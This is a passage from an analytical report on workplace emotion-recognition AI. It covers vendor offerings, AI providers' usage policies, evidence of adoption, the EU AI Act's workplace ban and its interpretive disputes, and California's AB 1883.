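Microsoft kept the retired features for "controlled accessibility scenarios", such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. It evidently still saw some use for the software. Unlike most job applicants, the app's users receive the emotion reading themselves and can judge whether it fits the situation.

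Microsoft's announcement was also narrower than many headlines implied. Researchers pointed out in *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* (2022) that the retirement applied only to the Face service, and that promising to "carefully analyze" other systems that infer emotion was much weaker than promising to stop offering them. An expert quoted in VentureBeat's *Microsoft's new moves in responsible AI* predicted that emotion detection for market research and customer experience would "still thrive".

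In the same period, IBM ended its face recognition service, and Amazon and Facebook's parent company, Meta, scaled theirs back, but those services identified people, so these cases don't count as withdrawals of emotion reading. Zoom is a closer case. It was considering emotion features for its video meetings in 2022 when the campaign group Fight for the Future urged it not to add them (SiliconANGLE, 2022).

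### What the large providers allow in late 2026

Google's review doesn't seem to have ended the service it examined. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Detect faces* still listed "emotional state" among the attributes that customers could get for a face. The emotions are the same four as in 2015, and the service rates each one from "very unlikely" to "very likely", according to Google Cloud's *Features list*. Customers can't use the service to identify individuals, so Google has been stricter about identifying people than about estimating their emotions.

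Amazon's image analysis service, Rekognition, goes further than Google's and can label a face happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm or afraid, with a confidence score from 0 to 100. In the AWS documentation page *Emotion*, Amazon warns that the label "is not a determination of the person's internal emotional state" and forbids customers to use it in ways that violate the European Union's AI Act. A related page, *FaceDetail*, describes the output as a judgement about the face's physical appearance.

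Amazon says Rekognition only detects expressions, but it returns labels such as "sad", which describe emotions rather than facial movements. A developer who receives "sad" with 92% confidence can put it next to an employee's name without mentioning Amazon's warning that the software only detects expressions. Amazon could prevent this by returning descriptions such as "lip corners down" instead.

Companies that sell general models can't easily remove emotion recognition, because a model that can describe a photograph can usually describe the mood of the person in it. They rely mainly on rules for their customers, which vary considerably from company to company.

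The November version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids customers to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. This closely follows the EU's ban, and OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists the same practice. But OpenAI doesn't limit the rule to Europe, so an employer in Texas that uses OpenAI's models has to follow it too. The position is less clear outside work and education, because OpenAI also bans using biometric data to infer "sensitive attributes", which might or might not include a shopper's mood.

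Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans building or supporting systems that infer a person's emotions in any setting, again with an exception for medical or safety reasons. However, the same part of the policy permits analysis that people "have agreed to", including in consumer apps where a user has opted in. That makes sense for a mood diary, but an employer whose staff have signed consent forms might try to rely on it too. Anthropic doesn't say whether an employee's agreement counts.

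Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule about emotions, but it forbids using biometrics without legally required consent, monitoring people without their consent, and making harmful automated decisions about employment without human supervision. Where the law allows it, a manager who has the team's consent and makes the final employment decisions could apparently ask Google's models how the team is feeling.

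OpenAI and Anthropic say they monitor compliance, but outsiders can't tell how often either catches an employer breaking these rules. Employers can also avoid the rules by running a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

### Signs of growth

Emotion AI is spreading at work, according to several reports from 2026, but many of the tools they describe don't read faces. The table lists the main examples from Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*, which draws on reporting by The Atlantic, and from *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

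| Tool | What it analyses | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| MorphCast, which has a Zoom extension | Faces in video meetings | Participants' emotions |
| Lorry cameras with software from Visage Technologies | Drivers' faces | Fatigue and loss of concentration |
| Software in MetLife's call centres | Agents' voices | Energy, pace and tone |
| Patty, a headset assistant at Burger King | Cashiers' speech | Friendliness |
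| Aware, an add-on for Slack | Written messages | "Sentiment and toxicity" |

Only MorphCast clearly infers emotions from faces. The lorry cameras check drivers' faces for tiredness to prevent crashes. Driver monitoring is probably the most successful use of face-reading software at work, and it avoids most of the objections because it measures something that matters for the job and doesn't infer the driver's emotions. But it puts a camera in front of the driver all day, and a supplier could add emotion labels later.

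The voice and text tools range from emotion recognition to something like a checklist. If a MetLife agent sounds tired, a picture of a coffee cup appears on the screen. Patty tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). That requires no inference about feelings, although it may still add to cashiers' emotional labour.

Tech Brew reports that the market for emotion AI could triple to $9 billion by 2030. Allwork.Space's *Emotion-Reading AI Is Entering The Workplace, Raising New Questions About Employee Privacy* (2026) gives nearly the same figures in a summary of views from Korn Ferry, a consulting firm, so the two articles may be repeating one forecast. Growing from $3 billion to $9 billion in four years would require annual growth of about 32%. Neither article explains the method behind these figures, which cover voice, text and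 other signals as well as faces. Forecasts like this help vendors attract investors and customers, and they are poor evidence of what employers will buy.

Figures on workplace monitoring in general are also easy to misread, because they don't measure how many employers track emotions. Allwork.Space reports that more than 70% of employees are subject to some kind of corporate monitoring, and InternetUA cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that about 60% of large companies use monitoring software. These figures show that employers are willing to watch their staff closely, but the software may log only keystrokes, screens or locations.

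Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta have all shown interest in collecting data on how people feel at work, according to patent records described in The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). InternetUA adds that the patent applications cover voices and gestures as well as faces. Microsoft's inclusion is consistent with the researchers' warning that it had made a firm promise only about its Face service. Meta has patented a wearable that would analyse speech, listening all day and picking up sounds such as sighs and laughter, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings*. Companies sometimes file patents just to stop competitors from owning an idea.

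The most direct recent evidence from workers is *Bossware Comes to California*, a report published in October 2026 by a coalition of research and labour organisations. The report names dozens of monitoring products and draws on the experiences of 25 workers in industries including healthcare, warehousing and hospitality, according to Lansing (2026) in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the organisations, called the tracking of workers' emotions "one of the most scary things" they learned about. He was wrong to say that it requires facial recognition and eye scanning, since software can infer emotions from a voice or a message. Twenty-five accounts can't show how common the practice is, and the coalition is campaigning for stricter laws. But workers often don't know what their employer's software does, so surveying them could easily miss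 emotion tracking.

Companies continued to sell emotion AI for hiring after HireVue withdrew. Researchers analysed 229 websites of companies selling it for recruitment, according to an abstract listed in a US government repository alongside *What should we do with Emotion AI?*. The companies promised more accurate hiring, better-fitting candidates and a way to tell whether applicants were being authentic. The websites are better evidence of supply than of use, because a company can have a website without having customers.

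### Four explanations for slow uptake

If facial emotion recognition has spread more slowly than its vendors hoped, at least four reasons could explain it, and each would lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Objections and reputation | Well-known companies retreat after campaigns, while obscure vendors and less controversial signals carry on |
| Poor accuracy | Companies drop the software where they can check its results, and return to it if it improves |
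| Weak demand | Products fade without any campaign, and few customers use them even when they are available |
| Legal risk | Companies change their products and terms around the time a law arrives, mainly for the uses it covers |

HireVue fits the first prediction well, since the complaint came before the change and its chief executive named the outcry as a reason. McStay's interviewee at a global technology firm had also said clients were holding back for fear of bad publicity. But Burger King announced a system that monitors cashiers' speech, which suggests companies expect less trouble over voices than over faces. Google and Amazon are harder to explain this way, since both are as famous as Microsoft and still sell emotion labels. Perhaps few people notice a feature that only software developers use.

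Poor accuracy partly explains HireVue's withdrawal, because the company could measure how much the extra data improved its predictions. Microsoft also cited scientific doubts. But many buyers never find out how accurate their software is. A manager with a mood dashboard has nothing to compare it with, so inaccuracy alone wouldn't lead the manager to stop using it. Poor accuracy also isn't fully separate from criticism as an explanation, since unreliability was one of the critics' main objections and they may have drawn companies' attention to it.

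There is little evidence about demand. Kahn reported that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used its automated predictions in January 2021, which would be around 140 of the 700 companies it served. The rest had people review the videos. Parker said the feature was becoming more popular, but by then it no longer used faces. Affectiva, the best-known emotion recognition company, became part of a driver monitoring business, perhaps because reading emotions for advertisers didn't make enough money, or just because cars looked like a bigger market. Google and Amazon still offer emotion labels, but this is weak evidence of demand because keeping an old feature costs them almost nothing.

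Weak demand is also the explanation least likely to appear in public evidence, because companies get good publicity for dropping an unpopular product on principle but have no reason to announce that they dropped one because nobody bought it.

Legal risk may have contributed to the early withdrawals, but it can't be the main reason, because they came years before the EU's ban. EPIC's complaint asked a regulator to act, and by September 2021 Reuters was already reporting that the AI Act was on its way, with stricter checks for hiring software. The law's influence has been much easier to see since 2025. Amazon names the Act in its documentation, and OpenAI's rule covers the same settings as the ban, with the same exceptions. OpenAI also updated its policies in January 2025 "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", shortly before the ban took effect, though the changelog doesn't mention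 emotions.

On this evidence, objections probably helped bring about HireVue's and Microsoft's withdrawals, and they succeeded at HireVue partly because facial analysis added so little to its assessments. It is much less certain that they slowed adoption overall, because there is hardly any public record of how many employers rejected the technology over these objections.

Sales records could give researchers better evidence of why companies withdrew emotion reading. If legal risk matters most, sales of facial tools for the workplace should have fallen after February 2025 in Europe but not in the United States, which has no federal ban. If objections matter most, facial tools should sell worse than voice tools of similar accuracy and price, even where both are legal, and the gap should widen after a well-publicised campaign.

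### Fewer readings, or readings of something else

Critics might have stopped some companies from reading faces without reducing the amount of emotion inference. HireVue is the clearest example of a company that switched methods. It stopped analyzing faces and relied more on language, which it said had become a better predictor. Zoom's users can now get facial emotion analysis from an add-on, regardless of what Zoom decided.

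But most of the voice and text tools weren't adopted as substitutes for cameras. MetLife has used its voice software for years, and call centres adopted such tools because their staff work by phone. Language software has also improved greatly since 2020, so text analysis would have spread even without objections to facial analysis. Those objections may have influenced whether some companies chose to analyse faces, voices or text, but there is little sign that they caused the growth in voice and text tools.

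Switching from faces to speech or text does little for the people being analysed. The Americans Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed were hardly more comfortable with an employer analysing their speech or text than their faces, and the arguments about emotional privacy and consent still apply.

General-purpose AI models make withdrawing emotion recognition features less useful as a remedy. When Microsoft retired its feature, developers who depended on it had to find another supplier or give up. Today an employer can upload a recorded interview to a general-purpose model and ask how nervous the applicant seems. The employer hasn't bought an emotion recognition product, so no vendor has a feature to retire in response to a campaign. Only the law, or the provider's terms if they cover this use, can forbid it.

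## European Union law: the workplace ban and the rules for other uses

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025. The ban applies even if a software provider's terms allow the use or staff have signed consent forms. The Act permits the technology in shops, cars and homes but attaches duties to it, the most demanding of which won't apply until December 2027.

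The ban, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, forbids companies to place on the market, put into service or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which aren't binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and explained in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. All the language versions have been available since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur).

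### Selling, installing and using a system

The ban applies to providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and to deployers, who use it. A provider places a system on the market by first supplying it in the EU as part of its business, even if it doesn't charge. This applies whether customers download the software, use it through the cloud or get it inside a camera. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, which includes a company building one for itself.

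"Use" is the broadest of the three. The European Commission counts misuse as use, so an employer that uses an emotion recognition tool on its staff breaks the ban even if the vendor's contract forbids this. The same reasoning should cover an employer that uploads an interview to a general-purpose model and asks how nervous the applicant looks. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if someone uses the output inside it, so a Dutch employer's recruiter can't avoid the ban by working from Texas. But a person who uses a mood app for personal reasons isn't a deployer, because the definition excludes non-professional use.

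### What counts as inferring an emotion

The Commission wants "emotion" to be interpreted broadly. One of the Act's recitals gives eleven examples, including embarrassment, satisfaction and amusement, and under the guidelines a vendor can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". Monitoring employees for boredom or students for attention also counts as emotion recognition, so calling the output "engagement" probably wouldn't avoid the ban either.

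The ban doesn't cover everything software might detect about a person at work. The table shows how the Commission's examples apply to systems an employer might use on staff.

| System | Does the ban cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A camera that counts a newsreader's smiles | No | It only detects an expression |
| A camera that infers from a missing smile that a cashier is unhappy | Yes | It infers an emotion from the face |
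| Software that detects a driver's fatigue | No | Fatigue and pain are physical states |
| Software that infers mood from typing rhythm | Yes | Typing rhythm is biometric data |
| Software that infers mood from written words | No | Written words aren't biometric data |

Canon's smiling door would probably have been lawful under this clause, because it detected smiles and apparently inferred nothing from them. The ban therefore does little for people who object to employers demanding displays of emotion. It is also unclear whether the ban applies if software only counts a cashier's smiles and the manager concludes from a low count that the cashier is unhappy. Under the guidelines, the ban covers a detected expression once it is "used for" inferring emotion, but the clause is about AI systems that infer emotions, and here the manager infers the emotion.

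The ban's exclusion of text may matter more in practice. An employer may not use software to infer from a call-centre agent's voice that the agent is miserable, but it could apparently transcribe the call and run software on the words. The GDPR would still apply to the transcript.

### Who counts as being at work

The European Commission treats any physical or virtual space where people do their assigned work as a workplace, including cars, building sites and video calls. The ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also protects job applicants, although the clause doesn't mention them.

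Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) gives the example of a company that records job interviews with a tool that also scores candidates' faces and voices for signs of enthusiasm, confidence, stress or disengagement. The company hopes the tool will be less biased than its interviewers, but the ban has no exception for that purpose.

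This clause does not protect customers. A call centre may track its callers' anger, for example to help agents cope with them. Budapest Bank's analysis of its callers would therefore not have broken the clause, although it broke the GDPR. A supermarket may use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided it has safeguards and doesn't track its employees.

Reporting only team averages does not clearly exempt an employer from the ban. The guidelines treat software that monitors a team's emotional tone from faces and voices in video calls as prohibited. This presumably applies even if the manager sees only a figure for the whole team, because the software has to infer individuals' emotions to produce it. The ban does not cover a system that measures the general noise and mood of a crowd without inferring any particular person's emotions.

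The Commission also allows call centres to use emotion recognition to train their agents if the results never reach the personnel department and don't affect anyone's assessment, promotion or working relationship. This fits the ethical arguments well, since many of the objections concern readings that reach the employer. But the Act's workplace ban has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and a court might refuse to add another.

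### The medical and safety exceptions

The Commission rules out wellbeing programmes, the most obvious use for an employer to claim as "medical". In its view, therapeutic use means using medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. General stress monitoring doesn't qualify, nor does a system meant to detect burnout or depression among staff. The monitoring programme in Sun's Chinese office would therefore have been illegal in the EU, even if every employee had signed a consent form.

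The guidelines allow emotion recognition that helps autistic employees understand their colleagues, or makes work more accessible to blind or deaf people. These examples are hard to reconcile with the rule about medical devices. An app that tells a blind employee that a colleague looks pleased improves accessibility but is not obviously a therapy, so its maker may not know whether it needs certification first.

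"Safety" covers life and health but not property, so an employer can't use the exception to catch thieves. It could measure the stress or concentration of someone who works with dangerous machinery or chemicals, but couldn't then use the readings to judge that person's performance. Even for a permitted purpose, the employer has to show an objective need, check whether something less intrusive would work, and limit how long the system runs and whom it covers. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand.

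### Three disputes over the wording

The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions "or intentions" from biometric data. The ban doesn't use that term and mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that inferring intentions seems to be outside the ban, for example when software detects from an employee's face in meetings that they intend to resign. The Commission reads the clause as including intentions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025) interprets the guidelines that way too, and the German agency's summary repeats that reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority also reads the ban as covering both emotions and intentions, whether a system identifies or infers them.

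The wording supports the narrower reading. The legislators used "intentions" in the definition but not in the ban, and a court may hesitate to add a word to a rule that carries large fines. However, the ban doesn't mention biometric data either. The Commission takes both elements from the definition, extending the ban to intentions and limiting it to biometric data. Anyone who rejects the extension needs a reason to keep the limit. Without that limit, the ban would also cover systems that infer emotions from text.

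This dispute won't matter for many products, because they predict intentions from emotions. Sun tried to use a record of mood readings to predict who would leave the company, and those readings would have been illegal by themselves. The hard case is a model that predicts resignations directly from faces, without inferring emotions first. The guidelines also leave open whether the ban covers inferring personality. HireVue's old software used faces to rate traits like dependability, which is neither an emotion nor an intention. If such software never inferred an emotion, it might escape the ban, though the Act would still treat it as a high-risk hiring tool.

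A second dispute is over the definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, data from a person's body or behaviour is biometric only if it allows or confirms their unique identification. The AI Act's definition leaves out that condition, and the Commission applies that definition to the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that recital 14 of the Act calls for interpreting the term "in the light of" the GDPR. Under the GDPR's definition, the ban would not cover emotion recognition that can't identify anyone.

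The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the ban better. An employer rarely needs a face to identify who is at a desk, because it knows who has logged in. If the ban applied only to data that can identify someone, a vendor could reduce each face to a few muscle movements, discard the image and attach the result to the employee's login, and the employer would get the same file. Still, vendors have a serious argument based on recital 14, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

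The third dispute concerns software that infers emotions as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool that also reports how the speakers feel. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers this. Two of the Commission's examples support different answers. In one, an exam system that tracks students' eyes to catch cheating is lawful, but not if the institution also uses it to detect anxiety. In the other, a stadium may use a system that looks for aggressive spectators even though it also reads the emotions of security staff, because assessing staff isn't its main objective.

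These examples are easier to reconcile if the test is whose emotions the user wants to detect. The exam system is meant to watch the students, while the stadium's system captures the guards only incidentally, though the stadium must still make sure that they suffer no disadvantage. By that test, an employer that switches on the emotion feature of its transcription tool breaks the ban. It is less certain whether the vendor also breaks it by selling the tool with that feature. A footnote in the guidelines refers to technology "capable of inferring emotions" when it goes on the market. Taken literally, that could describe almost any general model that accepts pictures, which is very unlikely to be what the Commission meant.

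### Why legislators banned it

Recital 44 gives the reasons for the ban, and each corresponds to an objection critics had already made. The quotations come from the guidelines and from a copy of the recital published by the German data protection firm DATUREX.

| Reason in recital 44 | Objection it adopts |
|---|---|
| "limited reliability" and "lack of specificity" | The software doesn't work well enough |
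| Expressions vary across cultures, and errors may lead to "discriminatory outcomes" | It errs more for some groups |
| It can be "intrusive to the rights and freedoms" of the people concerned | It invades privacy and offends dignity |
| The "imbalance of power in the context of work or education" | Consent is often not free |

Barrett and colleagues used reliability and specificity as two of the tests in their review of facial expressions, which the Commission cites. In its guidelines, the Commission names privacy, human dignity and freedom of thought as the rights most at stake. The objection about manipulation doesn't appear in the recital, perhaps because other clauses of the Act deal with it.

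Only the first two reasons depend on how well the software works. EU institutions have to keep the list of banned practices under review, so a vendor with a much more accurate product could argue that the scientific concerns were out of date. But the imbalance of power would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

The reliability argument also fits poorly with the Act's medical and safety exceptions. If the science is too weak for a staff appraisal, it is odd to trust it near dangerous machinery, where a missed warning could kill someone. A defender of the Act could reply that medical devices must pass their own checks, and that an unnecessary safety warning harms a worker much less than a bad mark in a personnel file. Both replies are reasonable, but they show that the ban depends as much on how employers use the readings as on whether the readings are accurate.

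### Shops, cars and toys

Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition outside work and education as "high-risk." High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. Some providers may also need an outside body to check their system before they can sell it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment didn't change the workplace ban, which has applied without interruption.

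For some products, the postponement effectively lasts beyond December 2027. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A shop could therefore buy a new mood-reading camera in 2030 that never had to meet them. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, which is unfortunate because the technology needs improvement.

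Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally has had to inform the people exposed to it, with some exceptions for law enforcement. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendment didn't generally delay the Act's transparency duties. People should get the information no later than their first exposure to the system, so a sign that a shopper can read only after the camera has analysed them comes too late.

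This rule requires only that people be informed, so a clear notice on the doors of São Paulo's metro would have satisfied it. Passengers in the EU would have to rely on the GDPR to be given a choice.

Two other bans in the Act deal with manipulation. One covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, and doesn't list moods. Both apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A toy that uses a child's sadness to push the child into something dangerous could be illegal. An online shop that shows offers to customers who look sad would usually fall outside both bans, because one unwanted purchase is rarely a significant harm, even if the shop gains a lot from thousands of them.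 The European Commission notes that data protection and consumer law still apply to uses like these.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the workplace ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore pay up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk or transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

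National authorities supervise most employers. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. So if an employer used another company's chatbot to judge its staff's moods, a national authority would deal with the employer and the AI Office with the company that made the chatbot.

As of early December 2026, there doesn't seem to be a confirmed fine under the workplace ban. Several websites describe early fines, but no regulator's announcement or major news report appears to support these claims. The lack of confirmed fines doesn't show that employers are complying. Authorities have been able to impose fines only since August 2025, six months after the ban began, and some countries were late in setting up those authorities. Workers also can't complain about software they don't know their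 employer is using. The clearest sign so far that the ban has had an effect is the wording that companies such as OpenAI and Amazon have added to their terms.

### Too narrow or too broad?

The EU's data protection bodies wanted a much wider ban. In a 2021 joint opinion on the proposed Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and said it should be prohibited. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that they would have made exceptions only for specific uses in health or research. Their ban would have covered shops, advertising and toys.

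EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* offers an argument for going that far. EPIC attacks the tools' scientific basis, which it traces to "heavily criticized studies" linking emotions to particular expressions in every culture. It also objects that the tools are biased and help powerful people control workers and students. If the scientific criticism is right, it also applies to a shop's camera. The argument about control, however, justifies treating work differently, because an employee can't walk out the way a shopper usually can.

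That defence justifies excluding customers from the ban, but not excluding text analysis. Employers have the same power over their staff whether software analyses faces or messages. The Americans whom Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed minded both kinds of analysis almost equally, even though people choose their words more deliberately than their expressions.

EU law has partly closed this gap for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. A 2024 directive on platform work forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data are biometric. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. They may also pass stricter rules than the AI Act, so they could extend the same protection to all workers.

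The opposite complaint is that the ban stops employers from helping people. The company in the hiring example wanted fairer interviews, and biased interviewers do real damage, but it could ask every candidate the same questions and have several people mark the answers instead of scoring faces. The ban also applies however accurate a tool is. That would be a strong objection if unreliability were the only reason for the ban, but a perfectly accurate tool would make it even harder for staff to keep their feelings from their employer.

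Burnout is a harder case, because an employee may be the last to notice it, and software that picked up the signs early could spare them months of illness. Under the guidelines, an employer can't use such a system, even if every employee wants it. That prohibition would be easy to defend if the readings went to a manager, but it is much harder to defend for an app that the employer pays for but whose readings only the employee can see. The Commission already tolerates something similar for training call-centre agents, and it could extend that allowance to private wellbeing tools. An employer relying on it would still be taking a legal risk, because the Act itself has no such exception.

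## California's 2026 ban and the law in other places

California's Assembly Bill 1883 (AB 1883) bans employers from using AI to infer staff's emotions, whether the software analyses faces, voices or chat messages. The EU's workplace ban does not cover inferences from text. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026 as chapter 853 of that year's statutes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 because it has no urgency clause or start date of its own. *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, gives the same date.

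### What the law forbids

GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) gives the final text, which defines an employer as any person or government body that employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through someone else. The definition includes cities, school districts, the University of California and businesses that get their workers from a labour contractor, and it has no exemption for small firms.

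A "workplace surveillance tool" is any system that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour "by means other than direct observation by a person". This includes cameras, headsets and chat monitoring software, but not a supervisor who notices a scowl. Employers may not use such a tool with AI on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". They also may not use one to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the brain or nerves.

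ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the ban as covering predictions from biometric data, but the law's text doesn't limit the ban to such data. The text also doesn't define "emotional state" or mention intentions. Software that predicts resignations from login times is probably outside the ban unless it infers something like unhappiness to make the prediction.

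The law has no exception for consent, so an employer can't rely on signed forms, and it has none for medical or accessibility purposes. An employer might break the law by giving a blind employee an app that describes colleagues' expressions, if the app reports that one of them looks annoyed. The law might also cover a wellbeing app that shows readings only to the employee, though the employer could argue that it paid for the app but never used it "on" anyone.

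Unlike the EU's ban, AB 1883 doesn't apply to vendors as such, so they can keep selling emotion recognition in California. An earlier version would have banned AI tools "capable of" recognising emotions, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). Under the final wording, the ban depends on how the employer uses the tool, so an employer can keep a camera system with an emotion feature as long as it doesn't use the feature on staff. California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) advises employers to ask their suppliers of camera analytics and call monitoring whether any feature scores "sentiment" or "engagement", and to turn off any such feature for employees.

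### An unclear exception for safety

The law doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that employers may infer emotions for safety, or only that safety tools remain legal if they don't infer emotions.

The wording favours the first reading. The condition seems to apply only to "otherwise", and if it applied to safety tools too, the sentence would add nothing to the ban. Legislators also removed a clearer condition from the May version of the bill, which allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions, among other things.

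But the drafting history also gives some support to the second reading. The official summary of one later draft described safety uses as exempt, and the next summary dropped that description although the clause hadn't changed. Barnes & Thornburg seem to take the second reading, since they say employers may use tools for safety or other purposes if those tools fall outside the ban.

I think the first reading is somewhat more likely to prevail, but an employer would be unwise to depend on it. Under that reading, the law sets few limits on safety uses. The European Commission expects an employer to show an objective need and consider less intrusive methods, while the Californian text requires neither. An employer could say it scores staff for anger to prevent violence, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real purpose.

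A separate exemption covers work on aircraft, defence, space and national security, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract.

### Small penalties and uncertain enforcement

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the text doesn't define a violation. Barnes & Thornburg point out that the total could grow quickly if the authorities count by employee, use or incident. Suppose a call centre scores 100 agents on 20 working days. At one violation per employee, the maximum would be

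100 × $500 = $50,000.

At one violation per employee per day, it would be

100 × 20 × $500 = $1 million.

If installing the system counted as a single violation, the maximum penalty would be only $500. A court can also order an employer to stop and can award punitive damages.

The Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, may investigate and issue citations, and public prosecutors may also bring cases. Earlier drafts required the commissioner to enforce the law ("shall"), but the final text only permits it ("may"). According to the California Assembly's floor analysis, *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), enforcement could cost the commissioner millions of dollars because the office mainly deals with wages and hours. The state's Department of Justice expected no significant impact on its work, so the department was unlikely to bring many cases, according to the analysis. Both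 estimates were for the broader bill of May 2026, so the final law may cost less to enforce, but neither suggests that the state was planning a major enforcement effort against emotion recognition.

It is uncertain whether employees can sue. The bill's author removed their right to do so in the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, but another clause still lists "an employee" among those who may recover the penalty. Separately, California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many employment law penalties. Lawyers for employees will probably try both routes. If neither works, workers would depend on officials to enforce the law.

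### How the bill became narrower

Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, a Democrat, wrote AB 1883 after a similar 2025 bill, AB 1221. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored AB 1883. The March 2026 version covered facial, gait and emotion recognition and let workers sue, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026).

By April the bill allowed facial recognition only for opening locked devices or secure areas. In May, legislators changed this to a ban on using it to make inferences about workers for firing, deactivation or discipline. They later removed facial recognition and gait analysis from the bill, along with a ban on inferring protected characteristics, such as religion or disability, or protected activities, such as organising a union. Another round of amendments removed coverage of independent contractors and the explicit right to sue. The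 Senate passed the amended bill by 29 votes to 9, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026), and the Assembly agreed by 56 to 8.

The April hearing is the best record of the arguments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the hearing, *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), called the practices the bill targets "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". As evidence that such tools exist, it quoted Affectiva's marketing, but that passage promoted a product for behavioural research, not staff monitoring. The unions gave a more relevant example, the voice software that MetLife and Humana have used in call centres. They said it showed supervisors which agents had been prompted most often to change how they sounded. They also argued that such tools could miss cultural differences in expression and label some ways of speaking "aggressive".

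Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that California's main privacy law was designed for consumers, and that employees have less power than customers. The law also exempts public employers and many small businesses, which AB 1883 covers. The group described how people feel on a given day as "literally what privacy is made of". It expected businesses to propose convincing exceptions, but thought other methods could serve the same purposes.

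The business coalition, which included the trade group TechNet, wanted to keep tools that detect unsafe driving, shouting or calls for help, and bad behaviour towards customers. Few of these need emotion recognition. A microphone can detect a scream without estimating how frightened someone is, and a camera can detect that a driver is holding a phone. The coalition argued more persuasively that the law could restrict how employers use the results, especially for punishment, without banning the tools. That would protect people from losing their jobs over an inaccurate reading, but it wouldn't help someone who objects to having their feelings recorded at all, or who acts cheerful all day because of the camera.

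Local governments worried that the bill could outlaw ordinary security cameras, identity badges and programs like Slack, which routinely collect information about staff. They objected mainly to the clause on protected activity, because a camera might unintentionally record a union meeting. The committee thought its amendments had resolved most of these concerns, and legislators later removed the clause. The objections are much weaker against the final law, which applies only when an employer uses AI to infer emotions or collect neural data.

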